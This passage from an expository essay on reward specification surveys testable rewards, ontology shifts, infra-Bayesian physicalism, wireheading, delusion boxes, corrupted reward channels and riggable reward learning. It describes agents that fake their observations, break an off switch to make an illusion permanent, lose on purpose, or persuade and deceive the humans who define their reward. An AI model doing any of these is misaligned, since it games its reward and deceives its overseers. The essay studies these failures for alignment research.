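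To find φ, he also needs a translation in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹, which doesn't have to be a true inverse. Suppose the agent wants to predict the effect of action x in the new model. It can translate its current state into the old model, apply x there, and translate the result back. With good translations, this detour gives nearly the same answer as the new model does, and the same holds with the models swapped. The models should also agree on what the agent sees. Let Tˣ be a model's table of transition probabilities for action x, and A its table of observation probabilities, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. De Blanc minimizes

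Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over all states. The paper misprints the two terms with A, but the correct terms are clear from its text.

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model is a corridor of four cells, with a reward of 1 for standing at the right end. The agent observes only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then switches to a corrected model, in which the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values. In the best result, the two cells at each end correspond to the two cells at that end of the old corridor, and the middle cell is about equally likely to be the old second or third cell. The right end keeps its reward of 1 and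 every other cell gets 0. If the old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models with the same actions and observations, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also compares transitions between hidden states, whether or not the agent could ever observe them. Suppose a designer writes the reward for hypothesis T₊ of the two-button problem, and the agent then switches to T₋. The mapping matches the states that a₊ leads to in the two models, so the agent keeps pressing a₊. The method gives a definite answer here, but the translated reward still depends on a difference that no test can show.

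### One reward for every model

A testable reward carries over to another model without translation, because it is defined for every predictive state. When the agent changes its model, it computes the predictive states of the new hidden states and applies the same reward function. This works for any model that uses the agent's actions and observations. Kosoy describes these rewards as "automatically defined in all ontologies", where an ontology is roughly a model with its own list of states.

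In the four-cell corridor, the designer could define the reward as the probability of seeing the right end after a step left and then a step right. This test succeeds only from the right end. The same is true in the five-cell corridor, so the agent would still go to the right end.

But the designer could also have chosen the test "three steps left, with the left end first appearing on the third". In the four-cell corridor, this test also succeeds only from the right end, but in the five-cell corridor it succeeds only from the cell next to the right end. De Blanc mentions standing in that cell as a possible but less plausible answer to the agent's crisis. By picking a test, the designer chooses between these answers, perhaps without realizing it.

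Someone has to write the reward over predictive states, and this is hard. The five weights for load/unload in Baisero and Amato's study were almost unreadable. Kosoy acknowledges in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that there is no "simple natural way to specify" testable rewards. It would be easier to write a reward for the states of one familiar model and have a rule extend it to all predictive states.

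### Extending a reward on the two-bit box

Suppose a designer models the two-bit box with only three states, 00, 01 and 10, in which every action redraws the bits as 01 or 10 with equal probability. Starting from any of these states, the model makes the same predictions as the full box, because in both, each button shows 1 with probability 1/2 after a redraw. But the model can't describe a box that starts with both bits equal to 1.

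The designer gives the three states rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent then receives a box in state 11 and adopts the four-state model. Because a testable reward is affine, the rewards for 00 and 11 must add up to the same total as those for 01 and 10. The reward for 11 therefore has to be 0.9, even though the designer never considered that state.

With rewards of 0, 0.7 and 0.8, the same equation gives state 11 a reward of 1.5, which is above the top of the scale. The designer could divide all the rewards by 1.5 without changing which policy is best. But the agent would still pursue a state the designer had never thought about, and value it almost twice as much as the best of the other three. If that seems wrong, the designer has to change one of the original rewards.

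De Blanc's mapping can't produce the reward of 0.9, because it gives each new state an average of the old rewards, and an average of 0, 0.4 and 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. Kosoy writes that she doesn't know whether his mapping leads to a testable reward and sees no reason why it should. In this example, the mapping either breaks the affine condition or changes the rewards that the designer had assigned.

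A model with fewer states doesn't determine how its rewards extend to the other states. Suppose the designer's model contains only 01 and 10, with rewards of 0.4 and 0.5. The rewards for 00 and 11 must then add up to 0.9, but the reward for 00 can be anything from 0 to 0.9, so 00 could be the best of the four states or the worst.

### Choosing among the extensions

One rule Kosoy considers is to choose the flattest extension, meaning the affine function whose slope has the smallest norm, or size. If size is ordinary Euclidean length, 00 and 11 both get 0.45. But Kosoy points out that the natural norms on the space of predictive states are not Euclidean, and that the flattest extension is then usually not unique. For example, one could measure steepness by the gap between the highest and lowest reward on the square of predictions. The designer's two rewards make this gap at least 0.1, and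 every R(00) between 0.4 and 0.5 gives that minimum.

Another option is to project every predictive state onto the line through 01 and 10 and use the reward at the resulting point. A projection that preserves the prediction for button X sends 00 to 01, so 00 gets a reward of 0.4. One that preserves the prediction for button Y sends 00 to 10, so 00 gets a reward of 0.5. Other projections give other values, so choosing a projection amounts to choosing the missing reward.

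Kosoy's remaining suggestion is to use the extension with the shortest description. The description can be a computer program that runs the reward's experiment, if one exists. Alternatively, one could average over random extensions, with simpler ones more likely. The shortest-description rule works well in the corridor, where "step left, then right" is shorter to describe than the experiment with three steps left, so the rule would probably send the agent to the right end. It gives little guidance on the box. The agent could press X and report 0.4 for a 0 and 0.5 for a 1, or press Y and report the reverse. The programs for these two experiments are about equally long, so the choice between them could depend on the programming language.

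Kosoy leaves all of this to future research. Description length seems the most promising of her rules because it can select one extension without anyone specifying a geometry first. But the shortest extension may not be the one the designer would have wanted.

### The value ontology problem

In her 2023 agenda, Kosoy lists "value ontology" as one of five key problems for a theory of intelligent agents. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, whose utility depends only on its own observations. She considers this too narrow and has three objections to the usual workaround, which replaces a hidden utility with its expected value given the observations.

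Efficient learning algorithms rely on assumptions about the utility function. For example, an assumption that is natural when utility depends on the number of people with malaria may make little sense when it depends on the expected number given what a particular agent has seen. Without a theory that covers both utility functions, we can't tell whether the prior justifies the assumption.

She also objects that performance guarantees don't carry over, because the expected value mixes different possible worlds, as in the two-button problem. Her last objection is that agents with different sensors have different sets of possible observations, and no natural prior covers them all. There is then no way to define what it means for their preferences to be aligned.

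Testable rewards help with the guarantees, since Kosoy's regret bound applies to the hidden reward itself. They don't solve the problem of different sensors, because tests consist of one agent's own actions and observations. Adding a button to the two-bit box is harmless because the old reward can ignore the new tests. But if somebody replaces button X with one that shows something else, the agent can no longer run the tests that defined its reward.

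People and AI systems can also describe the same behavior using different features. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) studies how to infer what a person wants from their feedback when this happens. It shows that a model can be used in place of the person's own beliefs if the model meets a completeness condition and a linear translation maps its features to the person's in a way that fits those beliefs.

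Kosoy's agenda proposes another way to keep rewards on familiar states. The designer fixes an ontology and writes the reward for it, and each detailed model the agent considers comes with a translation into that ontology. However, an ontology can rule out real possibilities, as the three-state model rules out a box with two 1s. Kosoy asks why the world should conform to an ontology that only reflects what the agent happens to value. She therefore looks for "undogmatic" ontologies, which allow every possible sequence of observations. The space of all predictive states is one example, and a later note in the agenda reports many others, including finite ones.

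### Placing value on computations

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a reward that doesn't depend on any agent's observations. Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism in an AXRP podcast interview (2022) as a theory for agents that can't assume their hypotheses include the true environment. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them.

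Kosoy and Appel first consider giving every physical theory its own translation into the things the agent values, such as paperclips. They reject this because it makes strange laws easy to state. One example is a law that the fine-structure constant, a basic constant of physics, doubles if all the paperclips are red. Written in terms of particles and fields, this law would be extremely complicated, so an agent that prefers simple theories would ignore it. But once a theory includes a definition of paperclips, stating the law takes only a few more words.

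Physicalist agents place value on the computations that the physical universe carries out. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. Rewards therefore have the same domain even under theories that differ on what the world consists of. All physicalist agents share this domain too, so it is easy to define what it means for two of them to have the same reward, as Ogren (2025) points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

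The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that determines which computations a universe carries out. Roughly, a computation takes place if something physical depends on its result. Ogren's example is 7 × 9, which doesn't take place anywhere if nobody works it out and nobody arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. The dependence can be partial. For example, if a lamp lights with probability 0.8 when a program's output is 1 and with probability 0.2 when it is 0, the two distributions overlap by 0.4, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.4.

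In the original version, the transform could show that a computation was running but never that it wasn't. Kosoy and Appel therefore required that running more computations never make an outcome worse, which they call the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must then be the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of the agent are never bad. No world could be worse than one in which nothing that matters exists. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that this is odd, since people can imagine worlds they would call net negative.

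Ogren presents a new version of the transform that removes this requirement, and credits the mathematics to Kosoy. The new version keeps the possibilities in which as little computation as possible takes place, so an agent using it can conclude that a program isn't running. The drawback is that narrowing a hypothesis can now add possibilities that the broader hypothesis excluded. Ogren's example has one physical state and a computation with two conceivable results. An agent whose hypothesis allows every combination confidently concludes that the computation isn't taking place. If the agent narrows the hypothesis to one result, it concludes that the computation is taking place.

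Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in their original essay and expected it to somehow harm the agent's ability to learn. It is too early to tell whether they were right. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the framework. Proving a bound for physicalist agents like the one for testable rewards would first require a suitable definition of regret, which is still missing.

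## What can an agent not value if its reward must be testable?

A testable reward applies to every model because it depends only on what the agent's own tests can reveal. People also care about some things their own tests can't reveal, including what happens to the world after they die.

### Deaths that all look alike

Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. Assassins open fire, and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. Blocking them will destroy the robot but may give the person time to escape, so it can be the best choice.

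Kosoy assumes that actions and observations go on forever, so her formalism doesn't directly cover an agent's death. A simple fix is to add a special observation, "dead", which the agent receives in every round after its death and never before. But then any given test has the same prediction after every death, so all deaths share one predictive state, and a testable reward has to give them all the same value, d.

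Suppose the robot earns 1 per round while it and the person are both alive, and 0 per round if it outlives the person. With d = 0.5, it will block the bullets rather than let the person die. But it would value jumping off a roof during the attack just as much, even though that saves nobody. With d = 0 or less, it has no reason to block the bullets. No value of d makes the robot prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't.

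A semi-instrumental reward could distinguish these deaths by how likely a rescue seemed at the robot's last observation. Such a reward is again the perceived effective reward, so low regret would not show that the robot had learned which deaths save people.

Kosoy also considers an agent that becomes a "ghost" after death, which means it keeps receiving observations of the real world but its actions have no effect. For an AI connected to a camera in a room, the hypothesis that the video continues after shutdown might be fairly simple, so a prior that favors simple hypotheses could give that hypothesis some weight. The robot could then prefer the death after which its ghost would see the person alive.

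Kosoy calls this "a very fragile construct" and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behavior. One weakness is that experience can't change the relative odds of two hypotheses that differ only after death, because they make the same predictions before it. Suppose the robot gives the ghost hypothesis a probability of 0.3, and sets d to 0 if there is no ghost. Blocking the bullets is then worth 0.3 per round. If standing aside would leave the person wounded, which the robot values at 0.4 per round, it will stand aside.

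### Giving up guarantees, or asking an adviser

Death is usually a trap, and Kosoy's regret bound assumes there are no traps. One alternative is to give up learnability and require only that the agent be Bayes-optimal, meaning it maximizes expected reward under its prior. The designer can then use many "dead" states that look the same but have different rewards, depending on whether the person survived.

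Kosoy thinks this requirement is too weak because it guarantees nothing about any specific environment, and too strong because finding a Bayes-optimal policy takes an impractical amount of computation. She hoped to replace it with a slightly weaker requirement and a weaker form of learnability.

Her other proposal uses delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can consult an external adviser. The agent learns to avoid every trap the adviser knows about. Its policy approaches the best one given the adviser's beliefs, even if the adviser couldn't have found it alone. Rewards for dead states can then be arbitrary, but rewards for living states must still be testable, and the agent needs a safe way to run the experiments that measure them.

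Kosoy finds it plausible that a regret bound holds in this setting, but she left the proof to future work. The proposal suits the bodyguard because an adviser may know which rescues tend to succeed, even though the robot will never see whether its own rescue did. But the robot can't correct the adviser's mistakes about what happens after its death.

An agent of this kind would also help the adviser shut it down if the adviser acted to do so. Kosoy speculates that human self-sacrifice works in a similar way, with society as the adviser. This would explain why individuals sacrifice themselves, but not why humanity as a whole would. She thinks this limit fits our intuitions.

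### Utility for histories that end

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) takes a different approach for Hutter's AIXI, giving a value to histories that stop. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. After that, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1, and researchers often interpret the missing probability as a chance of death.

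On this interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter assign a utility to every history, finite or infinite. The agent maximizes expected utility, and an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. A designer could therefore give a history that ends in front of the bullets a higher utility than one that ends in a fall from a roof. But the utility depends only on what the agent did and saw, so two deaths that follow the same history have the same utility, even if the person survives only one of them.

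The missing probability could also represent ignorance about what comes next. In that case, Wyeth and Hutter have the agent consider every way of assigning it and assume the worst.

The choice of interpretation can change the best action. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. The reward in round t counts with a factor of 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If a missing prediction means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

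2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per round, because no reward is lower. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, and action 2 is better.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death and ignorance interpretations give the same value when 0 is the lowest possible reward. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. For the bodyguard, the death interpretation is more useful because it lets the designer choose the value of each ending, whereas the ignorance interpretation fixes that value at the worst possible continuation.

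### Illusions that the agent can switch off

An agent's observations can also stop reflecting the world while the agent is still alive. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. In each round, the agent can program the box to change what it observes.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares four idealized agents that can use a box to change their own observations, including any reward signal. It argues, without full proofs, that three of them would use the box constantly. An agent that maximizes a reward signal would set the signal to its maximum. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it would start using the box no later than when it thinks the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds for r̄ = 0.5. An agent with a goal defined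 by its observations would fake those observations, and an agent that tries to predict its observations would make them easy to predict. The fourth agent wants to learn about its environment, so it would avoid constant use of the box because fake observations would hide the outside world.

A testable reward can avoid this problem. Suppose the agent can turn on a filter that makes the two-bit box's display always show 1, and switching the filter on or off doesn't change the bits. Let the reward be the predicted probability that the test "turn the filter off, press X, see 1" succeeds. Turning the filter on doesn't increase this reward, because the probability still depends on the real bit.

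However, the agent could break the off switch while the filter is set to show 1. The test would then always succeed, so the reward would be 1 whatever the bits were. Unless the agent has another way to get a high reward, it has a reason to do this. Testable rewards therefore protect against temporary illusions but can encourage the agent to make an illusion permanent. An adviser could help, because breaking the switch is irreversible.

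Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends defining utility by the agent's model of the environment. This requires an accurate model, but he points out that agents with inaccurate models have much simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair. This is a good answer to errors that show up in experience, but it doesn't help with the broken switch, because a model can predict every observation correctly and still be wrong about the bit behind the filter.

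### Corrupted rewards

An agent's ability to expose a false reward often depends on what other sources of information it has. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al.) describes a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then shows the maximum reward, although the true reward may be small.

They prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy has at least half of the worst possible regret in some environment. Every environment with true rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. The corruption also changes, so the agent sees the same rewards in both. If a policy's true rewards over n rounds total G in the original, they total n − G in the mirror image.

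Let M and m be the best and worst possible totals in the original. The policy's regret there is M − G. In the mirror image, the best total is n − m, so the regret is (n − m) − (n − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. This generalizes the two-button problem, where swapping the good and bad states also leaves every observation the same.

Assuming that only a few states are corrupt isn't always enough to identify the true rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other state provides evidence against the reading in the shower. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, that two states show rewards of 0 and 1, and that at most one of them is corrupt. The true rewards could still be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

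The robot can do better if it can also learn about one state from another, for example by asking someone in the kitchen about the shower. If both states give the same information about both rewards, and at most one state is corrupt, the information must be correct. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2q states gives the right answer. A single state that the designer has made safe is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such sources can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can reach every state.

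If every state gives false information in a consistent way, the robot can't distinguish this from a world without corruption. Some test can detect any other kind of corruption. For example, the robot can expose the short circuit in the shower, so a testable reward can treat it as an error. But the designer has to set the limit on how many states are corrupt.

An agent with no second source can still reduce the risk, without finding out which states are corrupt, by choosing at random among many states with high observed rewards. This helps if high rewards are common and corruption is rare. In an easy class of environments, where the agent can stay in any state, a well-tuned version loses at most about 0.06 in reward per round if one state in a thousand is corrupt.

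### Rewards that the agent can influence

Asking people about the reward also creates a risk that the agent will influence their answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximize it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is the goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if that is the goal.

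If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, because the agent's policy affects which reward function it can expect to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. The child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree and the child just doesn't know their answer.

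A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each color is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

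Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent in a small grid world where it knew both parents would say "doctor" if asked. As long as it asked neither, its goal remained an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions. It avoided both parents and went to the banker's money, an outcome it valued at 4.9 but whose true reward was −0.1. An agent whose goal was defined by what the mother would say if asked went directly to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

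With a fixed testable reward, the agent has no such choice of reward function. But if the reward is the average answer a human would give when asked, as in one of Kosoy's examples, the agent can still influence it by persuading or deceiving the human. The reward is still testable, but it may no longer measure what the designer wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual. A designer could tell the agent to maximize the reward that would have been written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but this doesn't change what the envelope would have contained.

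This solution can conflict with testability. At the start, "ask the mother, hear 'banker'" is an ordinary test, so an experiment could measure its probability. But if the child does something else and the mother later changes her mind, there may be no experiment left that reveals what she would have said at the start. The goal then depends on a fact that can no longer be tested.

Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Avoiding this requires settling a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

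### People one will never meet

Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values depend on the real state of the world, including parts we will never observe. He values the happiness of people he will never meet. He may want someone who went missing ten years ago to have a happy life, without finding out whether they did. He also wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him.

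A testable reward can depend on tests the agent never runs. Alice can therefore value the welfare of distant people as long as some sequence of actions, such as travelling to Africa and looking, could reveal how they are. She can also value a happy smile differently from a forced one if a longer conversation would tell them apart.

Wentworth imagines an AI that learns values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. The AI might conclude that people don't mind a genocide as long as it stays out of the news. A thorough investigation is also a test, though a much longer one than looking at a picture, and a reward based on what it would find could avoid this mistake.

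Suppose the missing person lived happily abroad and then died, leaving no trace. While he was alive, someone could have found him, so a testable reward could count his happiness in those rounds. After his death, no test can show whether he had been happy, so the reward can no longer depend on it. An agent can therefore value a good life while it lasts, but it can't later value that life having happened unless some evidence remains.

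Wentworth raises a harder case when he asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. If nothing the agent could do would reveal whether ghosts are happy, a testable reward can't depend on their happiness. He thinks it isn't even clear what it would mean to satisfy such a value. He sees the difficulty as working out which things in the world, if any, a person's concepts refer to.

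The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine would give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Nozick argued that we have reasons not to plug in, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. If nothing a person did inside the machine could reveal the tank, their predictive state would be the same as a real novelist's, so a testable reward would have to value both lives equally. A semi-instrumental reward could still depend on the decision to plug in, because that decision is part of the history.

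People outside could see the tank. If they could get a message to the person inside, that person could test for the tank by asking them. If the machine could fake every message, the person inside could not use the outsiders' knowledge, but a designer outside could still use it when deciding whether to build such a machine.

### Values that no experiment can teach

A value can guide choices even if no test bears on it. In the two-button problem, an agent that thinks T₊ more likely than T₋ should press a₊. Wentworth adds that to make a decision, an agent only needs to estimate how its actions would change its total utility, not know the total itself, and that a prior is enough for this.

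The agent has no way to correct its prior. A second agent that thinks T₋ more likely should press a₋, and no observation would bring the two agents' probabilities closer together, even if they shared what they observed forever.

Suppose two hypotheses predict the same observations under every policy, but no policy is close to optimal under both. Then no agent can reduce its regret per round to zero under both, however patient it is. This result doesn't apply to a hidden fine that nobody can avoid, because such a fine doesn't change which policy is best.

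Requiring an agent's reward to be testable doesn't imply that untestable things aren't worth valuing, unless we add a premise such as that a difference no test can show isn't a real difference. Someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine because its experiences aren't real can accept every theorem in Kosoy's essay and still reject this premise. A designer who rejects it can also choose a testable reward so that the agent can learn from its mistakes.

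Kosoy calls the bodyguard's self-sacrifice "entirely reasonable", though her Flying Spaghetti Monster example may suggest that untestable values are silly. Her proposal with the adviser also allows arbitrary rewards for states in which the agent is dead and so can't test anything.
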